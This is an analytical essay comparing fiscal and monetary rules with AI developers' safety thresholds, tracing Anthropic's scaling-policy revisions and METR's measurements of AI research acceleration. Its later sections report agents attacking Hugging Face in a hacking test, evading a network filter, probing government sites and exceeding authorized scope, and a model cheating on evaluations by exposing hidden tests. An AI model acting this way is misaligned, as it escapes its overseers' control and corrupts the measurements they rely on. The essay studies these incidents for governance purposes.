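The Bank was more careful than the Federal Reserve about exceptions. It called them knockouts, and the OBR's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), from Britain's official budget forecaster, lists three. The guidance would cease to hold if:

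- inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or more
- medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer sufficiently anchored
- the low interest rate put financial stability at risk

The first knockout is the most precise, but it depends on the committee's own forecast. The Bank of England gave the third to a separate Financial Policy Committee, so the people who set interest rates could not invoke it alone. A knockout would end the promise, but the Bank's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) said there was no presumption that a breach would lead to an immediate rise in rates. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explained how it had chosen the threshold and the knockouts, which gave outsiders something to check later decisions against.

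The Bank had expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%, but it took about eight months. Official figures published in April 2014 put the rate at 6.9% for the three months to February.

By then the Bank had also changed the policy. In February 2014 it stopped using numerical targets and tied the path of interest rates to spare capacity, the unused labor and equipment in the economy. Nobody can observe spare capacity directly, and economists often disagree about how much there is. The Bank had therefore replaced a figure published monthly by the national statistics office with its own estimate. It did not raise rates when unemployment fell below 7%, and its next change was a cut in August 2016.

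Wieladek and Weale (2022), in *What are the Macroeconomic Effects of State-Dependent Forward Guidance?*, tried to measure the rule's effects. These are easier to isolate in Britain than in the United States, because the Federal Reserve announced its thresholds in the same statement as a program of bond purchases, while the Bank of England had last announced purchases more than a year earlier. After the Bank's August announcement, investors, forecasters and consumers disagreed much less about future interest rates. Wieladek and Weale used this fall in disagreement to identify the effect of the guidance, and estimated that it raised both output and prices by about 0.4%, a modest effect and much smaller than their estimate for the Bank's first round of bond purchases.

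The estimate deserves caution because it depends heavily on two dates, the announcement in August 2013 and the change in February 2014. Martin Weale also had a personal connection to the policy, since he sat on the committee in 2013 and was the only member to vote against the guidance.

In both countries, unemployment reached the threshold far sooner than the central bank had forecast, and the bank had not written down what would replace it. AI developers should expect the same problem, since they have been no better at forecasting capabilities than central banks have been at forecasting unemployment. They can prepare by publishing the next threshold along with the first.

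### The European Union's 3% deficit limit

Neither central bank had to do anything painful when its number was reached, but governments must do much more to comply with the European Union's deficit limit. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, set the limit at 3% of national output, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and possible fines for countries that use the euro. The European Commission, the union's executive, monitors deficits and recommends action. The member countries' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, decide whether to follow its recommendations.

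Germany had pushed hardest for the pact and was among the first large countries to break it. France and Germany ran deficits above 3% in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving them to the last stage before sanctions. Too few ministers voted in favor, and the Council put the procedures against them on hold instead.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision to put the procedures on hold. The court ruled that the ministers had no power to invent an alternative to the procedure in the treaty. But it would not overturn their failure to reach a majority, so they could still decline to apply the rule.

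EU governments rewrote the Stability and Growth Pact in 2005. The deficit limit stayed at 3% of GDP, but countries got more time to correct a deficit above it and more ways to excuse one. Under the original pact, a recession normally counted as severe only if output fell by at least 2% in a year. After the reform, any fall in annual output could count, and so could a long period of very low growth.

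In 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the European Union tried to stop ministers from protecting one another from fines. Under the new rule, a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. The first serious test came in 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. Fines could have reached 0.2% of national output, or about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. The reform had given the Commission no new reason to recommend a fine.

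The union has been more willing to punish false reporting. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. The fine was small, it was for a specific act, and ministers did not have to decide how much austerity a country in recession could bear.

Greece shows how much the rule depended on honest statistics. In October 2009 a newly elected government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of output to 12.5%, and later revisions took it above 15%. For years, other governments and investors had judged Greece by its own figures, and Eurostat, the union's statistical office, had too little power to audit them.

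Governments can also get around a limit without falsifying anything. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, looked for this using the identity

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

The last term covers transactions that change a government's debt without counting toward its deficit. For example, if a government borrows €1 billion to cover a state railway's losses, the payment adds to the deficit. If it can record the payment as a purchase of shares in the railway, its debt still rises by €1 billion but its deficit does not. Many such adjustments are legitimate, and if none were used to hide deficits, they should have no systematic relationship with the deficit. Von Hagen and Wolff found that governments under the pact used them as a substitute for reported deficits, especially when a weak economy was widening the deficit, which is when obeying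 the rule hurts most.

An AI developer with a limit on one test score would have the same incentive. It could move a capability into a tool or a separate model that the test does not cover and still report every score accurately.

### The American deficit targets

The United States tried to make enforcement automatic. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set a deficit target for each year and required a balanced budget by 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the target, generally by more than $10 billion, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference. Half would come from defense and half from other programs, although Congress exempted Social Security, interest payments and several programs for the poor.

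Someone still had to determine the size of the cuts, and Congress gave this job to the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It held that deciding on the cuts was an executive job, and that the Constitution does not allow an official whom Congress can remove to do it. Congress fixed the constitutional problem in 1987 by giving the job to the White House budget office. But the forecasts that determined the cuts now came from an office that worked for the president, who had his own reasons to avoid cuts.

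Congress used the same law to raise the targets and move the balanced budget to 1993:

| Fiscal year | Original target ($ billion) | Revised target ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |

Every year, the government missed the target in force. The law made this easier by measuring the projected deficit around the start of the fiscal year rather than the actual deficit at the end. An optimistic forecast could avoid the cuts, and if the deficit grew during the year, the law required no further action. Congress could also lower the projected deficit by shifting payments into another fiscal year, as it did with a military payday.

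By 1990 the economy was weakening and the government was paying for the collapse of hundreds of savings banks. Meeting the next deficit target would have required automatic cuts of more than $80 billion, far more than either party would accept. Congress passed the Budget Enforcement Act instead. It capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required new tax cuts or benefit increases to be offset by savings or revenue elsewhere. Legislators now faced automatic cuts mostly because of laws they had passed, whereas under the old law a recession could trigger them.

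The deficit fell from about 5% of national output in 1986 to about 3% in 1989, and the targets may have helped through the threat of automatic cuts. But the economy was also growing, which reduces deficits without any rule, and one country's history is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Do budget rules work on average?

There are enough countries for researchers to compare those that have numerical budget rules with those that do not. Countries with rules tend to have smaller deficits, but the rules may not be the cause, because governments that already dislike deficits could be more willing to adopt rules.

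Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter combined the results of 30 studies in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (2018). Overall, the studies suggest that rules restrain budgets, but the evidence is weaker in the studies that seriously try to address reverse causation.

Caselli and Reynaud (2020), in *Do fiscal rules cause better fiscal balances?*, tried to separate the effect of fiscal rules from governments' own preference for small deficits, using data on 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. They relied on the spread of rules among neighboring countries, because a government is more likely to adopt a rule if its neighbors have one, and the neighbors' rules should not otherwise affect its budget. With this method, the average benefit of having a rule disappeared, but rules that scored well on an index of design still improved budget balances.

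One weakness of the method is that neighbors share recessions and financial crises as well as ideas about budgeting. Still, the result fits the European and American cases, in which the number mattered less than who measured it and what happened as a result.

### A duty to explain

The Bank of England is also subject to a much milder rule. The British government gives it an inflation target, currently 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it, and how long it expects the problem to last.

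The government introduced this duty in 1997, and the first letter came ten years later, after inflation reached 3.1% in March 2007. Governors have written many since, some because inflation was too low. Successive governors have followed the rule under different governments and economic conditions, including in 2022, when inflation peaked above 11%.

The rule is easy to keep, which largely explains this record. A letter doesn't commit the Bank to any particular interest rate, and the letters did not prevent the inflation of 2022. But the governor cannot choose when to write one, because the national statistics office publishes the number that triggers it. The Bank therefore has to explain itself when it would probably most like to say nothing. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for any threshold it does not yet trust enough to tie to a delay.

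### What went with compliance

Put side by side, the rules differ in who measured, who enforced and how much compliance cost:

| Rule | Source of the measurement | Who could enforce it | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 6.5% | Separate statistics agency | Nobody outside | Low | Kept, then replaced before the threshold |
| Bank of England, 7% | Separate statistics agency | Nobody outside | Low | Kept, then replaced before the threshold |
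| European Union, 3% | National governments, with Eurostat checking | Other governments, on the Commission's advice | High | Often broken, with no fine in the cases above |
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings | Government forecasts | White House budget office from 1987 | High | Missed every year, then replaced |
| Bank of England letters | Separate statistics agency | Nobody outside | Very low | Kept |

Compliance is most clearly associated with a modest response, as expected from the inequality in the previous section. The successes are therefore weak evidence that rules can bind. Neither central bank wanted to raise rates when its rule forbade it, so neither case shows what the bank would have done if it had wanted to.

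Compliance was also associated with independent statistics, but only in cases where complying was easy, so we can't tell from the table which of the two mattered. The failures are better evidence for independent measurement. Greece misreported its deficit, and American officials could avoid cuts by making an optimistic forecast. Both would have been harder if someone else had produced the number.

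The cases provide the least evidence about separate enforcers, because none of the rules had one with both independence and the power to act. The Commission could only recommend action in 2003, and when it later gained more power, it chose not to use it. The Comptroller General lost his role less than a year after the law passed. The three rules that institutions kept had no outside enforcer. This does not show that enforcers are useless, because one was not needed for a requirement as simple as a governor writing a letter.

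Four cases could not settle these questions even if they all supported the same conclusion. They are famous partly because something went wrong or changed abruptly, and rules that worked without incident attract less attention. The cross-country studies avoid this problem and also find that design matters, but they cover governments, which face voters and cannot go bankrupt as a company can. An AI developer would probably find a costly rule at least as hard to keep as a government would.

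In all four cases, the institution that had to obey the number could also change it, and did so when the number had become inconvenient.

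## How AI developers have treated their own thresholds

AI developers can rewrite their own rules too, and Anthropic has the longest record of doing so. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework. Anthropic lists nine versions of it between 19 September 2023 and 8 July 2026, five of them from the last five months of that period.

### From a pledge to pause to version 3.0

The first version of Anthropic's policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If its safety work fell behind, Anthropic wrote, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

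That version also included numbers, mostly about testing. Anthropic was to evaluate its models every three months, devote 1% of computing power to elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous capability. It measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of training computation with how efficiently the developer uses it.

After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and published four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and in one domain the company had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

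Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced the 1% figure and the buffer with general requirements. Anthropic had a fair reason to drop the buffer, since nobody could yet predict so precisely how far a model was from a capability. The longer interval is harder to defend. Staff had found that a three-month cycle made them favor frequent tests over thorough ones, but Anthropic had missed the deadline by only three days, which does not clearly justify adding three months. Outsiders can debate this because the rule contained a number and Anthropic reported whether it had met it. The other three lapses are much harder for them to assess.

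In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it would make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. This may well be right, but the change came eight days before the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4, and loosening a rule so soon before using it weakens confidence in the rule.

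Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the policy's central pledge, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The current terms are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where a promise to delay survives in two situations:

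- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until it matches their safety.

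Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and neither description contains a number. The descriptions also leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are less careful than others. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it already had that freedom, so the addition doesn't commit the company to anything.

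### Whether the pledge should have gone

Anthropic mainly argues that having to stop alone would be dangerous. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its policy, Anthropic adds that if a careful company stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

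Experience with older versions of its policy also led Anthropic to conclude that a list of required controls for future models was too rigid, because it could not know in advance which controls would work. Karnofsky, who has since joined the company, advocated the change, arguing that the strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake. He prefers ambitious public goals. Anthropic counts the pressure on its own staff among the old policy's successes, and hopes that a Roadmap it grades openly will keep up that pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with tying the company "to the mast".

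Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, by Anthropic's account, the old policy led the company to build stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into law. But the policy did not produce agreement on how dangerous any given model was, and governments acted slowly. A pledge to stop alone is easier to justify if it will soon become a rule for everyone, and by 2026 that looked less likely than in 2023.

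Mowshowitz objects that people relied on the promise, some of them in making important decisions, and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. He thinks breaking it makes later agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between other developers and governments. Many observers now expect the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business, and they ask why any other developer should bind itself if Anthropic cannot. Mowshowitz does give Anthropic credit for admitting, before the promise came due, that it would not keep it.

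In a second post on the same policy, Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also notes an awkward implication of its two columns. Anthropic presents its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low, so doing less than it recommends would not be enough by its own account.

Competition is a poor excuse for Anthropic's having made an unconditional pledge to pause when safeguards fall behind, though it would have been a good reason to make the pledge conditional. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, and pausing would do little harm to the company unless those rivals kept going. It could have said then that it would stop only if others did, which is a promise it could have kept, although fewer people would have relied on it.

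### A doubling in the pace of research

One threshold in the policy still contains a number. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which worries Anthropic because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. The company has redefined it repeatedly:

| Version | Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
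| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate levels: automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Doubling the rate compared with progress without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely |

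Version 3.4 defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9²). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

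Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. The current rate must be twice as high as each. The company can also declare the threshold met if it expects such a doubling, or if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

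In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. In that case, the models make research much faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace does not change. Anthropic reasoned that the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

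Each of these changes has a sensible explanation, but readers can still suspect that a company moved a threshold because its models were close to it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is a clearer example. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, but since version 3.3, in May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its models may significantly help relevant people, and concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one. A developer that changes a threshold this close to a decision could publish the result under both the old and new wordings.

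### From "not met" to "met"

With each new model, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that it had crossed the research threshold. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the level for automating entry-level research, but said that the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A commitment like this is useful to people drafting rules, because the response no longer depends on a test that has stopped giving clear results.

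Anthropic published its first Risk Report later that month. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

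In its August Risk Report, Anthropic again said that the pace had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. Its clearest tests had saturated, meaning that models already scored too well on them for further improvement to show.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. In its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more (the Claude Opus 5.5 card) and about 1.7 times (the Claude Haiku 5.5 card). Mowshowitz gives both figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

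METR then examined the question from 12 August to 29 October. It received internal data on unreleased models' test scores, computing power, and the pace of the company's algorithmic improvements, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated a roughly twofold speedup over a baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or threefold.

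The most precise evidence comes from a benchmark index that Anthropic maintains. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was about 1.7 using only the models Anthropic had released by then, and adding its newest internal models raised it to 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. With much less confidence, it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

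In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave little weight to this estimate, the most dramatic number in its report, because staff had answered quickly and one person's productivity does not translate directly into the pace of a whole company.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. Readers cannot examine much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers go faster.

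METR's factor of two is not the doubling in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the recent pace with an earlier period, whereas the policy also requires a comparison with what progress would be now without AI. The figures above show how much this could matter. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

and the ratio between the two is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. At the top of the confidence interval, with a pace of 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.1. So on these numbers Anthropic had probably not yet observed the doubling that its policy describes, though it was within the range of error. The calculation is rough. If AI was already contributing significantly before October 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true ratio is larger.

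Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy differently, and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. METR's formal position, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more careful. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold.

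Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus, the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as basing its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had warned in the previous amendment that it might meet the threshold imminently. A day before the declaration, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that particular model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

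Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The threshold's wording allows the company to act on a forecast, and the company did so by declaring early, shortly before a very large share sale. This counts in its favor, although a company can face legal trouble for hiding a known risk from investors.

### What the declaration set off

On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The word "activated" suggests a switch, but version 3.4 has nothing so simple. For this threshold, it lists five things that the company plans to do:

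- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- find ways around its own safeguards better than the outside participants in its bug bounty program do
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one external party

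Anthropic had begun much of this before the declaration. It had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached its goal on testing its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in two Risk Reports. A company should prepare before it reaches a threshold, but because Anthropic had done so much in advance, the declaration changed less than the word "activated" implies.

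None of the five items is a delay. Version 3.4 requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors, and neither seems to have existed in November. The leading American companies were too closely matched for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lasting lead. Strong evidence that every rival had its risks under control would also have been hard to find after AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems that summer.

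Another gap in the policy is that Anthropic defined this threshold as a rate of progress but tied some of the responses to individual models. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, this duty may not yet apply. Drafters can avoid this gap by tying the response to the same thing the threshold measures.

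Anthropic had said in a roadmap dated 19 October that rules about dangerous models might need an added element on the pace of development, and it planned a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company declared the threshold met about two months before it was due to say how the pace of its research should change in response.

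### The delays of 2026

Developers did delay models in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. For the most part they decided to do so after something had gone wrong.

In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, a title that suggests the existing rules did little to determine OpenAI's response.

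In September, OpenAI began a broader pause, stopping other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A published trigger would have left less room to disagree about which event caused the pause.

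OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Such failures can be counted, so OpenAI could have followed a numerical rule, such as a maximum share of test tasks in which the model exceeds its scope. The coverage mentions no such number.

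The closest case to a threshold being applied was OpenAI's handling of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI had published that level in advance, but defined it in words rather than numbers, and it acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it.

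Anthropic has held models back from general release as well. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company said in August it did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from customers does little to slow research if the developer keeps using it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* names Model 2 among the unreleased systems behind the acceleration that METR measured. Model 2 finished training in July, and two successors had followed by October.

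Twenty days after declaring its threshold met, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. Version 3.4 did not require the delay or specify six weeks, so the company made that decision at the time, though the declaration may have influenced it. Of Anthropic's measures that autumn, only the 14-day wait sets a number for future models.

These delays show that companies will sometimes stop without a rule, which is a fair argument for discretion. Nobody had predicted that agents in a hacking test would attack Hugging Face, and a threshold on a test score might have missed it. But a rule can also be based on incidents, so that the developer does not have to predict how they will happen. For example, a developer could promise that after a single unauthorized intrusion by one of its agents, it will pause a named class of training for at least 14 days and until an outside reviewer accepts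 the repairs.

### Grading the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that companies first made to the US government in 2023. It used a detailed rubric and based the scores on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored 13%. Apple signed a year after the first group, which may explain part of its low score.

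The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The method cannot distinguish a company that broke its promise from one that kept it without saying so, largely because the promises did not specify what evidence the companies had to publish.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

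Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a specific capability threshold for pausing development. In the same month, METR counted eight of twelve frameworks that set conditions for halting development. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework mentioned such conditions at all, while the grading assessed how well the company had specified them.

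A low score does not prove that a company is careless, because the scores depend on what it has written down and a cautious developer may write little. Even a high score would not have guaranteed that a company would keep its framework. Less than three months after the grading, Anthropic replaced the framework that the researchers had assessed, including its pledge to pause.

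## Choosing what to measure

A developer setting a numerical rule for its framework usually cannot measure the harm it wants to prevent, so it has to measure a substitute. A good substitute tracks the harm, and two people who compute it separately get the same answer. The developer cannot change it without changing the risk. Its scale also extends far enough to cover the levels that matter.

None of the seven main candidates does all of this:

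| Measure | Does it track the harm? | Same answer twice? | Can the developer move it without changing the risk? | Does it register at high levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Mostly | Yes, with more efficient methods | Yes |
| Capability scores | Partly | Only with a fixed test and scoring method | Yes, by testing weakly | Until models saturate the test |
| Safeguard performance | Partly | Only against a fixed set of attacks | Yes, by training on those attacks | Doubtful if models recognize tests |
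| Incident rates | Yes, but late | Only with the same monitor | Yes, by changing the monitor | Too late for the worst harms |
| Estimated probability of harm | Yes, if the estimate is good | No | Yes, by persuading the assessors | Yes |
| Speed of AI research | Indirectly | Poorly | Somewhat, through the choice of baseline | Yes, while its tests last |
| Elapsed time | No | Yes | Hardly, if the rule defines the start | Yes |

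### Training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can work it out from the hardware used and the length of the training run, and the scale has no maximum. It would be a nearly ideal measure if it determined what a model could do.

Training compute and capability were only loosely connected in 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% between the start of the year and October. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so a threshold on training compute would have missed most of them.

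A rule can also be based on how a company divides its compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. This split is hard to audit because much research serves both safety and capabilities. The group would therefore require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. An auditor would only have to check that they had published it, and a company that used this compute to improve its own models would also help its rivals improve theirs.

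### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Capability scores are closer to the danger because they measure what a model can do. One of the best known is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours:

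p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. h describes how hard a task is, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR (2026) rejects the common reading of h as the length of time that a model can work alone.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

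The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to delay any model with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours or more:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Delay |
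| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Delay |

The model and the test runs are the same in every row. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour figure is almost seven weeks of full-time human work.

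There is a case for each treatment. A stolen answer is little evidence of whether a model could do research unaided, but breaking into the grading system is direct evidence of hacking skill, which matters if hacking is the concern. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, even though it seems the neutral choice.

Under METR's standard method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score. OpenAI could therefore have released Sol under the 24-hour rule because Sol's cheating lowered its score. A drafter could keep the standard method but also require the developer to delay release if another way of treating cheating would put the model over the threshold. The rule should also specify the test instructions, since METR believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

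### Corrections and the end of the scale

A score can also change after the test. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A very capable model succeeds at most of the tasks, so the data only loosely determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and a flatter curve makes the estimated length longer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower a score of 28 hours to 22.4, and a developer that had delayed its model under the 24-hour rule would learn that the delay had been unnecessary.

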